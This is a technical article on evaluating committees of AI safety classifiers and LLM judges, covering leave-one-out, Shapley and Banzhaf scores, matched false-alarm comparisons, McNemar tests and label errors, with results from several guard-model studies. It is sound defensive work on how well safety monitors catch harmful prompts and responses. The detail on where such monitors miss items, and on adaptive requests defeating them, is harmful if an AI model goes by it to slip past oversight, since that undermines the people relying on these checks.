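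When a member is removed under the any-vote rule, the number of votes needed to flag an item, k, has to stay at one, because a threshold of zero would flag everything. Removing a member can therefore never reduce the committee's misses. Under unanimity, k has to fall with the number of members, n, so removing a member can never reduce false alarms. Both results hold regardless of how accurate the members are or whether their errors are independent.

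How often a member's vote decides the outcome depends only on how the other members vote, so a high count isn't evidence of the member's quality. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) marked answers by a majority vote of three LLM judges. It held out each judge in turn, counted how often the other two disagreed, and treated the held-out judge's tie-breaking votes as a reason to keep all three. A judge that voted at random would have broken as many ties. The count shows the maximum number of results a judge could affect, but the operator needs true labels to find out whether the judge broke the ties correctly.

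### One member with two opposite scores

In the earlier example, five independent members each miss 20% of unsafe items and falsely flag 10% of safe ones, and three flags are needed. Any one member is pivotal when exactly two of the other four flag the item, which happens on 15.4% of unsafe items and 4.9% of safe ones. Removing it gives these results:

| Committee | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
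| Five members, three flags needed | 5.8% | 0.86% |
| Four members, three flags needed | 18.1% | 0.37% |
| Four members, two flags needed | 2.7% | 5.2% |

When one of five equally good members is removed, its apparent contribution depends on the voting threshold k. If k stays at three, misses triple, so the member looks vital. If k falls to two, misses drop by more than half, so the member looks harmful.

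The word "majority" can leave unclear which convention a study used. A strict majority stays at three flags when a committee shrinks from five members to four, but falls to two when it shrinks from four to three. Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, faced the same problem when they considered adding a sixth LLM judge to the five that sorted 6,675 malicious requests into those for working code and those for knowledge. They decided against it partly because the rule would have had to change from three of five to four of six. One of the five judges also refused to label 123 of the requests, so the three-vote rule in effect became three of four on those.

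Combining misses and false alarms into one weighted error doesn't remove the problem. Suppose 1% of items are unsafe. If a miss counts as much as 20 false alarms, removing the member raises the weighted error under both conventions, so the member is useful. If a miss counts as much as 200 false alarms, removing the member and lowering k reduces the weighted error by 15%, but keeping all five members and lowering k to two reduces it by 24%. The threshold of three flags was too high for that weighting, and the removal score wrongly attributes the resulting error to the member.

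### Fairer ways to score a member

The simplest remedy is to report both conventions, with misses and false alarms separate. Together they show the full range of what the fifth place on the committee can do. In the example, whichever classifier fills that place, the committee's error rates are

$$\text{misses}=2.7\%+15.4\%\times m,\qquad \text{false alarms}=0.37\%+4.9\%\times f$$

where m and f are that classifier's miss rate and false alarm rate on the items where its vote is pivotal. Keeping k corresponds to m = 1 and f = 0, and lowering k corresponds to m = 0 and f = 1.

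An operator who wants a single figure for a member's contribution can hold the false alarm rate fixed. With three flags needed, the four remaining members have a false alarm rate of only 0.37%, compared with 0.86% for the full committee, so comparing miss rates directly overstates the fifth member's contribution. The four can match the 0.86% rate by also flagging a random tenth of the items that have exactly two flags. Their miss rate is then 16.5%, compared with 5.8% for all five, so removing the fifth member raises the miss rate by 10.8 percentage points at the same false alarm rate. Few operators would want random verdicts in production, but they are useful for scoring because a vote count has so few possible thresholds.

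Alternatively, the operator can replace the member and keep n and k the same. With everything else unchanged, a new member that misses 10% of unsafe items would lower the committee's miss rate to 4.3%, and one that misses 30% would raise it to 7.3%. This comparison suits most operators because they have a fixed number of places to fill.

The effect of dropping a panel member isn't directly comparable to the effect of replacing one. In *Thumb on the scale* (2026), a panel of four AI judges rated the difficulty of submissions and used the median rating. Dropping one judge changed the outcome in 3.8% of cases. When a single judge decided alone, switching to a different model changed the outcome on 7.9% of 378 submissions. Removing one of four judges is a smaller change than replacing the only one, so these rates don't show that the panel is about twice as stable. The paper acknowledges that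 the fair test would be to swap one of the four judges for a fifth, which it did not try. Removing any of the four moved the median by nearly the same amount, which shows that the panel doesn't depend on any one judge.

### Replacing members in clinical committees

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) designed a replace-one ablation for four committees of three LLMs. The committees answered 200 multiple-choice radiology questions by majority vote. The ablation swaps one member at a time for a model of similar family, size or role and recomputes the vote from stored answers. It is meant to check whether the committees' "synchronized failures", questions on which all three members choose the same wrong option, depend on the exact choice of members.

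These are the results for the original committees when the models had no reference material:

| Committee | Majority's accuracy | Best member's accuracy | Synchronized failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong mid-sized models | 86.5% | 86.9% | 4.5% |
| High-capacity models | 85.5% | 88.4% | 7.0% |
| Three sizes of Qwen | 80.0% | 79.9% | 7.5% |
| Mixed families and sizes | 80.0% | 82.9% | 4.5% |

Synchronized failures averaged 5.9% of questions. The average rose to 6.5% when retrieved reference articles were added to the prompt. It fell to 2.0% when the prompt contained one distracting sentence and a short explanation written by a radiologist who knew the answer. When the high-capacity committee had no reference material, about half of the majority's wrong answers were unanimous, so unanimity was weak evidence that an answer was safe to use.

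Leave-one-out scores can't detect synchronized failures, where all three members vote for the same wrong option. Removing any one vote doesn't change the result, so every member scores zero on that question. Replacing one member can't correct the answer either, because the other two still outvote the new one. If the new member is right, the question no longer counts as a synchronized failure, so a replacement can lower the rate of these failures without correcting any of the committee's answers to those questions.

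The dissenting vote may still be useful, since an operator can send cases with split votes to a person or, with safety classifiers, treat an input as flagged if any one member flags it.

### Near-duplicates hide each other's value

Suppose three classifiers vote on 100 unsafe items, and one vote is enough to flag an item. A and a near-copy of A catch the same 80 items. B catches 50, including 40 of those 80. Together, the three catch 90.

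Suppose a vote combines classifier A, an exact copy of A, and classifier B, and flags an item when any of them does. A and its copy catch the same 80 harmful items, B catches 50, and together the three catch 90. Removing either A or its copy changes nothing, because the other still flags the same items. Removing B loses 10 items, so B looks like the only useful member even though it catches the fewest. But removing both A and its copy reduces the number caught from 90 to 50.

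Under a two-of-three rule, the copies hide B's value instead. They always vote together, so the committee catches the same 80 items they do, and B's vote never changes a verdict. B therefore scores zero under both conventions. Removing A leaves a committee that catches 40 items if two flags are still needed and 90 if one is enough.

An operator can find such groups by removing members together, for example all those that share a base model or training data. If the committee is small, the operator can test every combination. Five members form 31 sub-committees, which give 80 rules when each is paired with every possible threshold. All 80 can be compared using the same stored table.

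*AmbiHTMLBench* (2026) tested all 31 combinations of five AI judges, using learned weights to predict people's preferences in 1,872 comparisons. It scored them by Brier score, the average squared error of a predicted probability, where lower is better. A combination of three judges scored 0.0653, and using all five made the score worse by 0.0025 (confidence interval 0.0009 to 0.0041). The study chose each combination on data separate from the data used to score it. Otherwise, the best of the 31 combinations would look better than it is.

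The ablation of a small guard model from Fastino Labs, which Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, describe, has the same pattern of overlap. The model gives a prompt a safety label, a list of harm categories and a list of jailbreak techniques. In the full rule, any of these signals is enough to flag the prompt. They come from a single network, so this isn't a committee of separate classifiers, but the votes combine in the same way. The table gives F1 scores:

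| Signals used | HarmBench | OpenAI's moderation set | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety label | 95.8 | 73.0 | 87.0 |
| Safety label and harm categories | 99.0 | 69.0 | 87.7 |
| Safety label and jailbreak techniques | 98.5 | 70.3 | 87.2 |
| All three | 99.3 | 66.9 | 87.3 |

On HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests, removing the jailbreak signal from the full rule lowers the score by 0.3 points, and removing the harm categories lowers it by 0.8. Removing both lowers it by 3.5 points, more than three times the sum of the separate drops, because each signal catches much of what the other does.

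On average, the jailbreak signal raises F1 by 0.2 points when added to the safety label alone, but lowers it by 0.4 points once the harm categories are included. Under an any-vote rule, an extra signal can lower F1 only through false alarms. When the harm categories already catch most of the same prompts, the jailbreak signal catches few additional ones but still adds false alarms. Zaratiana and colleagues left it out of their final rule.

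### Shapley and Banzhaf values

Leave-one-out measures a member's effect on only one committee, the full one, while the member's own accuracy measures its effect on an empty one. Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis (2026), in *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles*, make this objection and use two measures from game theory that also cover the committees in between. Let v(S) be the performance of a sub-committee S, such as the number of unsafe items it catches. For member i of a committee N with n members, the Banzhaf value β and the Shapley value φ are

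$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

A member's Banzhaf value is the average change in performance when it joins a group, taken over every possible group of the other members. Its Shapley value is the average change when it joins, taken over every order in which the members could join one by one. In *The Shapley Value of Classifiers in Ensemble Games*, Rozemberczki and Sarkar (2021) interpret a member's Shapley value for a single item as the probability that it casts the pivotal vote when the members vote in random order.

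In the any-vote example, when members are added in a random order, the first one to flag an item changes the verdict. The Shapley value therefore divides the credit for each caught item equally among the members that flag it. A and its copy share credit for the 40 items that only they catch, for 20 each. All three members share credit for the 40 items that they all catch, for about 13.3 each, and B gets full credit for the 10 items that only it catches.

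The Banzhaf value averages a member's contribution over the four groups the other two members can form, including the empty group. If only A and the copy catch an item, A is needed in the two groups without the copy, so its average contribution is one half. If all three catch an item, A is needed only when it joins the empty group, so its average is one quarter. A's total is 40 × ½ + 40 × ¼ = 30.

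| Member | Catches alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 33.3 | 30 |
| Copy of A | 80 | 0 | 33.3 | 30 |
| B | 50 | 10 | 23.3 | 20 |

Shapley and Banzhaf values both give A and its copy credit that leave-one-out does not. The Shapley values add up to the 90 items the committee catches, while Banzhaf values don't generally add up to the total. Both measures give equal values to interchangeable members and zero to a member that doesn't change any group's result.

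A member can have a high Shapley or Banzhaf value even if the committee doesn't need it. A has a Shapley value of 33.3, but the operator could drop it and catch just as many items, as long as the copy stays. Shapley and Banzhaf values are suited to sharing out credit or finding members to examine more closely, while the leave-one-out score is suited to deciding whether to drop a particular member now. In the GLiGuard ablation, if the safety label is treated as always present, the Shapley values on the average F1 are +0.4 for the harm categories and −0.1 for the jailbreak signal. These add up to the total gain of 0.3, but the four rows of the table show the best rule more directly.

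These values also depend on how the threshold is set for smaller groups, because v(S) requires a voting rule for each one. Sarpe and colleagues take a new majority in each group and break ties at random. Rozemberczki and Sarkar keep the threshold fixed, and an absent member adds no support to the correct label. This means no member can have a negative value, so they use a second calculation to measure each member's part in wrong verdicts. In their tests on web data, complex classifiers often contributed heavily to both correct and incorrect decisions.

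For a majority vote between two labels with random tie-breaking, Sarpe and colleagues prove that the Banzhaf value needs no enumeration of groups. If r members are right about an item and w are wrong, each member's value on that item is

$$\frac{\binom{n}{w}+1}{2^{n}}\ \text{if it is right},\qquad -\frac{\binom{n}{r}-1}{2^{n}}\ \text{if it is wrong}$$

The operator averages these values over all items. In a committee of five, a correct vote is worth 0.34 on an item that splits the members three to two for the right answer, but only 0.06 when all five are right. For A, its copy and B under a majority vote, the formula gives totals of 27.5, 27.5 and 5 over the 100 items. B's total is positive because its vote could be pivotal in a smaller committee, even though it never is in the full one.

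### One important detector among five

*Fusion Under Component Failure* removes members both one at a time and in groups, although its members are image detectors rather than safety classifiers. Three detectors produce five scores because one, AIDE, comes in three versions trained on different data. The main test set has 1,000 photographs of faces and 1,000 faces generated by StyleGAN, an image generator from 2019.

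After each removal, Singh and colleagues refitted a learned combination to the remaining scores. They measured its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen generated image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. With all five scores, the AUC was 0.9985.

| Removed | Loss of AUC |
|---|---|
| AIDE-GenImage | 0.0000 |
| AIDE-SD14 | 0.0001 |
| Swin | 0.0003 |
| Nonescape | 0.0023 |
| AIDE-ProGAN | 0.0106 |
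| AIDE-GenImage and AIDE-SD14 | 0.0000 |
| AIDE-GenImage, AIDE-SD14 and Swin | 0.0003 |

The group removals show that the three least useful scores are not masking one another, since removing all three lowers the AUC no more than removing Swin alone. AIDE-ProGAN provides almost all the performance. Its AUC is 0.9961 by itself, and the other four scores together add only 0.0024. Removing it changes the AUC only slightly but raises the share of image pairs ranked in the wrong order eightfold, from 0.15% to 1.21%.

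These removal scores apply to the learned combination, which, unlike an equal vote, can give a poor detector almost no weight. A majority vote of the five detectors was right on 85.5% of images, compared with 94.7% for AIDE-ProGAN alone and 98.2% for a logistic regression fitted to all five scores. AIDE-ProGAN caught 90% of the generated faces and Nonescape 99%, but AIDE-SD14, AIDE-GenImage and Swin caught only 54%, 50% and 34%, so the two strong detectors often lacked the third vote they needed for a majority. A detector that is harmless in a learned combination can make an equal vote much less accurate, so an operator has to compute removal scores under the rule that the committee will use.

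Dropping AIDE-SD14 and AIDE-GenImage from the learned combination seems well justified, since they use about two-thirds of the computing time and add nothing measurable. But the ranking of detectors didn't hold on a second test set of 80 screenshots, where AIDE-ProGAN's AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.456 and AIDE-SD14 had the highest AUC, 0.629. With so few images, every detector's confidence interval included 0.5, the value for random guessing, so AIDE-SD14 isn't necessarily the better detector. The fall in AIDE-ProGAN's AUC does show that its importance was tied to the first set. It was trained on images from a generator of the same type as StyleGAN. The real and generated faces also had different JPEG compression settings, so a detector could have told them apart by compression alone.

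A removal score also does not predict what happens when a detector fails in use, because the team refits the combination after a planned removal but not after a crash. For a single-pixel image, four of the five detectors gave no score and the fifth rated the image almost certainly real. The combination still returned a 99.85% probability that the image was AI-generated, because the team had never fitted it to data with missing scores. All three versions of AIDE failed together because they share a preprocessing step, so near-copies may also be poor backups. Singh and colleagues propose requiring scores from at least two different architectures before the system gives a verdict.

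### Acting on a zero or negative score

If a member scores zero, the operator can drop it to save computation, provided the voting rule stays the same and future traffic resembles the test items. An accurate member can also score zero. For example, a perfect classifier and its copy would both score zero under an any-vote rule, because removing either one leaves the other in place. Two zero scores therefore don't justify dropping both members. The operator should remove one and recompute all the scores before considering another.

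If removing a member leaves overall accuracy unchanged, that result needs more careful interpretation than no change in either error rate. For example, if the committee loses five correct flags and five false alarms, its accuracy stays the same, but it misses five more unsafe items. If the test set has few unsafe items, finding no change may only mean that it happened to include none where that member's vote decides the outcome.

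A negative score means that, under this rule and on these items, the member's pivotal votes did more harm than good. Before dropping the member, the operator should check whether changing k would fix the problem while keeping all members, and whether a better replacement is available. If neither option works, removing the member is reasonable, but the operator should confirm on new items that removal helps.

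In Kohli's panel of nine language models, six of the nine possible removals raised accuracy. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it most, by 1.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 0.1 to 2.6. This is a reason to test a panel of eight, but not to remove all six models. Gemini's errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o, so once Gemini is gone, the other models' votes decide the outcome on different items. Removing a model that raised accuracy in the panel of nine may then lower it in the panel of eight, or the reverse.

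Removal scores can also vary by type of harm. In the first section's three-guard committee, ShieldGemma flagged the fewest responses about financial crimes but the most about chemical weapons. On a test set made up mostly of fraud, its score would be near zero. An operator who dropped it for that reason could lose flags on chemical weapons, and the test wouldn't show the loss. Computing the scores separately for each category adds only one column to the table.

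## How to compare a committee fairly with its best member

Leave-one-out scores help an operator choose a committee, but the items used for that choice can't also show that the committee beats its best member. That comparison needs new items, and the operator has to settle every choice before looking at them:

1. Fix the criterion, for example the lowest miss rate at a false alarm rate of at most 2%.
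2. Divide the labelled items into a selection set and a test set. Keep rewordings of the same request in the same set, or the test will partly repeat items that guided the choice.
3. On the selection set, choose the members, their thresholds and k. Choose the best member there too, along with its threshold.
4. Write these choices down and keep them fixed.
5. Run the committee and the best member on the test set once.
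6. Count the items on which their verdicts differ, separately for unsafe and safe items.

### Choosing on the test data

A measured error rate depends partly on luck. Suppose five members each miss 20% of unsafe items in the long run, and their mistakes are independent. On a test set with 100 unsafe items, the luckiest member misses only about 15 on average. If the operator picks that member as the best and compares the committee with its score on the same test, the committee looks worse than it is, because that member would miss about 20 of the next 100. Kohli's comparison of nine judges has this bias.

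Choosing the committee on the test data biases the comparison in the committee's favor. This bias is usually larger than the one from choosing the best member on the test data, because there are more possible committees than members. Five members can form 80 rules, which include each member on its own. The best of the 80 therefore can't score below the best member on the data used to choose it, even if voting has no value.

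Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, measured how misleading the lowest error rate can be when many classifiers are tried. They tested 124 variants of ten standard classification methods on gene-activity data from two cancer studies, after shuffling the labels so that there was nothing to learn. The lowest error rate among the 124 had a median of 31% on the colon cancer data and 41% on the prostate cancer data. Boulesteix and Strobl conclude that presenting only the best result is unacceptable.

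When unsafe items are too scarce for two separate sets, the operator can use nested cross-validation. The operator divides the items into, say, five parts, makes every choice on four, compares the committee with the best member on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served as the test set. Varma and Simon (2006) tested a procedure of this kind in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, with an inner loop for tuning and an outer loop for estimating the error. The five rounds may select different committees, so the result describes the selection method rather than any single committee.

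The correction can be large. In *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*, Altman (2026) built detectors for a rare heart-rhythm disorder and at first selected their input features once, using all the development data. Repeating the selection inside each round lowered one model's average precision, a summary of precision over all thresholds, from 0.727 to 0.613. That model had an unusually large pool of features to choose from, so selecting only once probably inflated most of the other detectors' scores by less.

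### Matching the false alarm rates

A committee that raises fewer false alarms than its best member may just be flagging fewer items. If that member outputs a score, the operator can also reduce its false alarms by raising its threshold. The committee is better only if it catches more unsafe items at the same false alarm rate, or raises fewer false alarms at the same miss rate.

Classifiers that score alike at their default thresholds can differ widely when held to the same limit on false positives. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compares its own guard model with seven others. At default thresholds, the guard had an F1 of 88.8% on users' requests, and the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had 88.5%. When each threshold was set to flag at most 5% of safe requests, the guard caught 78.6% of harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. Qwen3.8-27B, another general-purpose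 model, caught 66.1%.

Ovalle and colleagues attribute the drop to reasoning models' scores, which they derived from the probabilities that each model gave to its verdict labels. These probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, so a threshold high enough to remove the false alarms also removes many correct flags. A prompted model can therefore look like the best member at its default threshold but not under a strict limit on false alarms.

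A committee of five has only five vote thresholds, so it is usually easier to adjust the member's threshold to match the committee's false alarm rate than the reverse. The operator should match the rates on the selection set, then report the rates that both reach on the test set, which will differ somewhat. With 1,000 safe items, a false alarm rate of 1% is based on ten false alarms. Ovalle and colleagues set their thresholds on the benchmark itself and advise users to choose new ones on a labelled sample of their own conversations.

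An operator who tunes the best member's threshold should also tune the committee's thresholds. If the other members stay at their defaults, the committee may do worse only because nobody tuned it.

### The ROC curve and its convex hull

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of unsafe items a classifier catches against its false alarm rate, with one point for each threshold. A classifier that returns only a label has a single point, and a committee has one for each value of k. Here are three points for a member with a score, and one each for two possible committees:

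| | False alarms | Unsafe items caught |
|---|---|---|
| Member, strict threshold | 1% | 60% |
| Member, usual threshold | 4% | 80% |
| Member, lenient threshold | 10% | 90% |
| Committee A | 2% | 65% |
| Committee B | 2% | 72% |

Both committees raise half as many false alarms as the best member does at its usual threshold, but they catch fewer unsafe items. To judge them, the operator needs to know how many unsafe items the member could catch at a 2% false-alarm rate, which none of its three thresholds gives.

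This figure comes from the convex hull, the line that a string would follow if stretched over the top of the points, from the corner where a classifier flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. Provost and Fawcett prove in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* that a weighted coin flip between two classifiers can reach any point on the hull. Here, applying the usual threshold to a random third of items and the strict one to the rest gives the member a false alarm rate of 2% and catches 66.7% of unsafe items. Committee A does worse than that and committee B does better.

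The hull also shows when a committee is worth choosing. Provost and Fawcett show that a classifier can have the lowest expected loss for some weighting of misses and false alarms, and some share of unsafe items, only if it lies on the hull of all the available points. Committee A lies below the member's hull, so it is never the best choice. Committee B lies above it and, if 1% of items are unsafe, is the best choice when a miss counts as much as roughly 8 to 25 false alarms. Outside that range, one of the member's own thresholds is better.

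For a member that returns only labels, the hull is a low standard. On the 850-item benchmark, WildGuard caught 94.2% of unsafe items with a false alarm rate of 15.4%. Ignoring a random half of its flags halves both rates, to 47.1% and 7.7%, so a committee with a 7.7% false alarm rate would beat the hull by catching just over 47.1% of unsafe items. If the member has a score that the operator hasn't used, this comparison makes the committee look better than it should.

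### McNemar's test for the items that differ

Even at equal false alarm rates, a difference of a few items may be chance. The committee and its best member judge the same items, so the right test uses pairs of verdicts. Suppose they give these results on 100 unsafe items:

| | Best member caught | Best member missed |
|---|---|---|
| Committee caught | 81 | 8 |
| Committee missed | 3 | 8 |

The committee catches 89 and the member 84. McNemar's test ignores the 89 items on which they agree and asks whether the other 11 split more unevenly than coin tosses would. If each of the 11 were equally likely to favour either side, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3, in either direction, would be

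$$p=2\sum_{i=0}^{3}\binom{11}{i}\frac{1}{2^{11}}=\frac{464}{2048}\approx 0.23$$

A difference this large would appear by chance in almost a quarter of such tests, so the result shows neither that the committee is better than its best member nor that the two are equal. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the committee's gain runs from a loss of about 1 percentage point to a gain of about 11. With three times as many items and the same proportions (24 misses corrected and 9 added), the p-value would be about 0.01.

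This exact test is conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that when there was no real difference, its result was significant at the 5% level in barely more than 3% of cases, even with 100 pairs. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed and lowers the p in the example to 0.15. The mid-p test isn't guaranteed to keep the false positive rate within 5%, but it did so in all 9,595 scenarios they examined. The operator should choose one version in advance, because the two can disagree near the 5% limit. For example, a split of 9 to 2 gives a p of 0.065 with the exact test and 0.039 with mid-p.

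The test also determines how many unsafe items an operator needs. If the best member misses only four items in the test set, a committee that catches all four and adds no misses gets a p of 0.125, or 0.06 with mid-p, so no committee could pass at the 5% level. A best member that misses 5% of unsafe items would miss about five in a set of 100, so even with a set that large, only a nearly perfect committee could pass.

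The same test applies to the false alarms that the committee removes and adds. But if the operator hasn't matched the operating points, a low p-value may only show that either the committee or its best member has a stricter threshold. The test also assumes that the items are independent, and 100 rewordings of ten requests provide much less evidence than 100 different requests.

### When the committee misses nothing

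A committee with no misses on the test set still has an unknown miss rate. If the true rate is m, the probability of seeing no misses in N independent unsafe items is (1 − m)ᴺ. The highest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of this result is the upper 95% limit. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same limit for side effects in small medical trials:

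$$m_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

If a test finds no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 10% with 30 unsafe items, 3% with 100 and 1% with 300. MagicSchool's judges caught all 570 of their severe test cases, which puts the limit near 0.5% for cases produced in the same way. That limit doesn't apply to borderline failures or to requests that an attacker adapts to the committee.

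The rule of three also applies to false alarms. One of Leong's methods for detecting changes in traffic raised no false alarms on 40 unchanged streams. Leong gives an upper limit of 8.8%, slightly above the rule's 3/40 (7.5%) because it comes from a two-sided interval, and notes that the result can't distinguish a 5% false alarm rate from zero.

### Wrong labels and related labellers

The calculations so far assume that the labels are correct. Ovalle and colleagues had a jury of LLMs label part of their training data and compared a sample of its labels with the majority vote of three human annotators. The jury agreed with the human majority on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. In a test set with labels of that quality, about 12 of every 100 request labels would differ from the human majority, more than the 11 items that decided the result in the McNemar example.

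Random label errors tend to hide a real difference between the committee and its best member. When the two disagree, one of them is right, but a wrong label counts the other as correct. If 12% of labels are wrong at random, the committee's measured gain in correct verdicts is expected to be 76% of its true gain.

Labelling errors distort measured miss rates more when unsafe items are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are unsafe and the labellers mark 1% of the safe ones as unsafe by mistake. The items labelled unsafe would then include 99 harmless ones alongside the 100 harmful ones, so a perfect classifier would appear to miss about half of them.

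Errors that the labeller shares with a member bias the comparison towards that member. In the extreme case, the labels come from the committee's own majority vote, and the committee's measured error rate is zero by definition. A labeller from the same model family as one member causes a weaker bias, which works against the committee if that member is the best one. A labeller that resembles most of the members favours the committee.

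Ovalle and colleagues scored two models on public benchmarks that the same models had helped filter. They wanted labels that fit their own safety policy, so they had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash judge every item, and removed the roughly 16% on which both models disagreed with the original label. This raises the two models' scores more or less automatically, because it removes items that both would have got wrong, while another model may lose items that it had right. Ovalle and colleagues also report results on the unfiltered sets, so readers can see how much the filter changes the scores.

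A practical way to handle wrong labels is to have people relabel every item on which the committee and its best member disagree, without seeing which of them flagged it. Only these items affect the difference in their total errors, and there are often few of them. Checking only the committee's apparent mistakes would favor the committee, because some would turn out to be labeling errors, while the best member's apparent mistakes would not get the same review. To estimate each one's error rate, people also need to check a random sample of the items on which the two agree, since both can be wrong.

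### A vote frozen before the test

Altman's heart-rhythm study made a clean comparison, but it had too few positive cases to settle much. The study tested detectors for Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, in which an extra electrical pathway in the heart leaves a subtle pattern on an electrocardiogram. Only 142 of the 66,951 recordings were labelled positive. Altman divided all the recordings into ten parts, developed the detectors on eight that contained 115 positives, and used a ninth for occasional checks. The tenth had 14 positives among 6,713 recordings, and Altman tested on it only once, after fixing every choice.

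Altman kept each patient's recordings in the same part wherever the data identified patients, and checked all the positive recordings for near-duplicates. The committee had two members, one based on wavelets (short wave patterns) and one on the shape of a typical heartbeat. It converted each member's score to a percentile rank, averaged the two ranks and applied one threshold to the average. "Vote" here therefore means an average rather than a count of flags.

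| | Positives caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Development data, best member | 87 of 115 | 37 |
| Development data, vote | 80 of 115 | 25 |
| Final test, best member | 8 of 14 | 10 |
| Final test, vote | 8 of 14 | 3 |

On the final test, the vote caught as many positives as its best member and raised 3 false alarms instead of 10. On the development data, it raised 12 fewer false alarms but caught 7 fewer positives. Average precision on the development data was 0.717 for the vote and 0.718 for the best member, so combining the two detectors didn't improve the overall ranking of recordings.

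The thresholds weren't matched, because each system used the one that gave its own highest F1 on the development data. A stricter threshold might have given the best member the same result as the vote, 8 detections with only 3 false alarms. It is also hard to rule out that the difference in false alarms was due to chance. McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.016 if the vote's 3 false alarms were all among the member's 10, and p = 0.09 if none were. Altman released the scores, so readers can check both points.

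A neural network had a higher average precision on the final test than the vote or any other model. Altman didn't switch to it because it had reached only 0.651 on the much larger development set, and with 14 positives in the final test, the confidence intervals of all the models overlapped. Switching would also have meant using the test data to choose a model.

Labels also affected the error counts in this study. Of the vote's 25 false alarms on the development data, 5 were recordings that the source database coded as a closely related condition, and 1 was coded as the disorder itself, but at a lower likelihood. Altman checked only the vote's errors for this, so subtracting these six from the vote's total without also checking the best member's 37 false alarms would make the comparison unfair.

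### What to publish

Altman published the models, the scores, the assignment of every recording to its part, and a log of each decision with the alternatives considered. A report on a committee of safety classifiers should include:

- the criterion, and when the team fixed it
- how the team divided the items, with the number of unsafe and safe items in each set
- every member, threshold and voting rule the team tried, including those it dropped
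- the miss rate and false alarm rate of the committee and of its best member on the test set, at matched false alarm rates
- the misses corrected and added, and the false alarms removed and added
- who or what labelled the items, and any relation between the labeller and a member
- the full vote table, including each item's set and every member's score

Readers can use the scores in the table to match the false alarm rates themselves. If the prompts are too dangerous to release, the table can list a number and a harm category for each item instead.

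## What measured safety committees gained and lost

Published tests of safety committees rarely meet all of these conditions. Of the studies below, Anthropic's test of a probe combined with a text classifier comes closest. At a fixed refusal rate, the combination stopped more attacks than either classifier alone, although the team tuned the weights on the test data. Most of the other studies compare the committee with something other than its best member, so it is hard to tell whether the extra classifiers were worth running.

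### Mixed judges against copies of one judge

In *HeteroGuard*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether three different small language models judge harm better than three copies of the same one. They sent 5,000 prompts from ten public datasets to five open-weight chat models. About a third of the prompts were ordinary requests, and the rest were malicious, complex or borderline. Six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters served as judges: GLM-4, Llama 3.1, Qwen3, Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma 4. Each judge read a prompt and its response, then answered 1 for harmful or 0 for safe.

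Six judges can form 20 different groups of three. Chen and colleagues ran all 20 on every chat model's responses, with two flags needed to mark a response as harmful. They compared these mixed committees with three runs of Llama 3.1 8B under the same rule, and with Llama Guard 3 on its own. The correct labels came from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. In this table, each figure for the mixed committees is the median of the 20:

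| Chat model | Judges | Precision | Harmful responses caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | Mixed | 52.5% | 43.6% | 3.5% |
| | Three copies | 43.6% | 49.6% | 5.4% |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 29.5% | 31.6% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Mixed | 23.1% | 49.5% | 10.8% |
| | Three copies | 32.8% | 37.9% | 4.8% |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 30.6% | 36.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Mixed | 27.0% | 68.2% | 12.9% |
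| | Three copies | 34.0% | 36.6% | 4.8% |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 57.6% | 13.2% | 0.6% |

On GLM-4-9B-Chat and the larger GLM-4-32B, the mixed committees had higher precision and fewer false alarms than the three copies, but missed more harmful responses. On the two Qwen models, the mixed committees caught more harmful responses but raised more than twice as many false alarms. On the fifth model, phi-4, the mixed committees caught 21.6% of harmful responses and the copies caught 30.6%, with almost the same false alarm rates (2.9% and 3.2%). Only about 1% of phi-4's responses were harmful, so the difference in harmful responses caught is four or five responses.

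Choosing by precision alone would mislead an operator here. Per 5,000 responses from GLM-4-9B-Chat, the typical mixed committee catches about 24 fewer harmful ones than the copies do and raises about 88 fewer false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a miss is less than about four times as bad as a false alarm. On Qwen3-14B, it catches about 33 more and raises about 280 more false alarms, so it is the better choice once a miss is about nine times as bad. An operator who considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore prefer the copies on GLM-4-9B-Chat and the mixed committees on Qwen3-14B, although in both cases the other option has better precision.

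### Whether the gain was only caution

The typical mixed committee flagged about 6.7% of GLM-4-9B-Chat's responses, while the three copies flagged about 8.9%. Chen and colleagues argue that the mixed committees' higher precision and fewer false alarms suggest that they did not gain merely by flagging less, but a stricter committee usually has both of these features too. The flagging rates are calculated from the share of all responses that were harmful, about 8%, which follows from the precision and "lift" (precision divided by that share) that they report.

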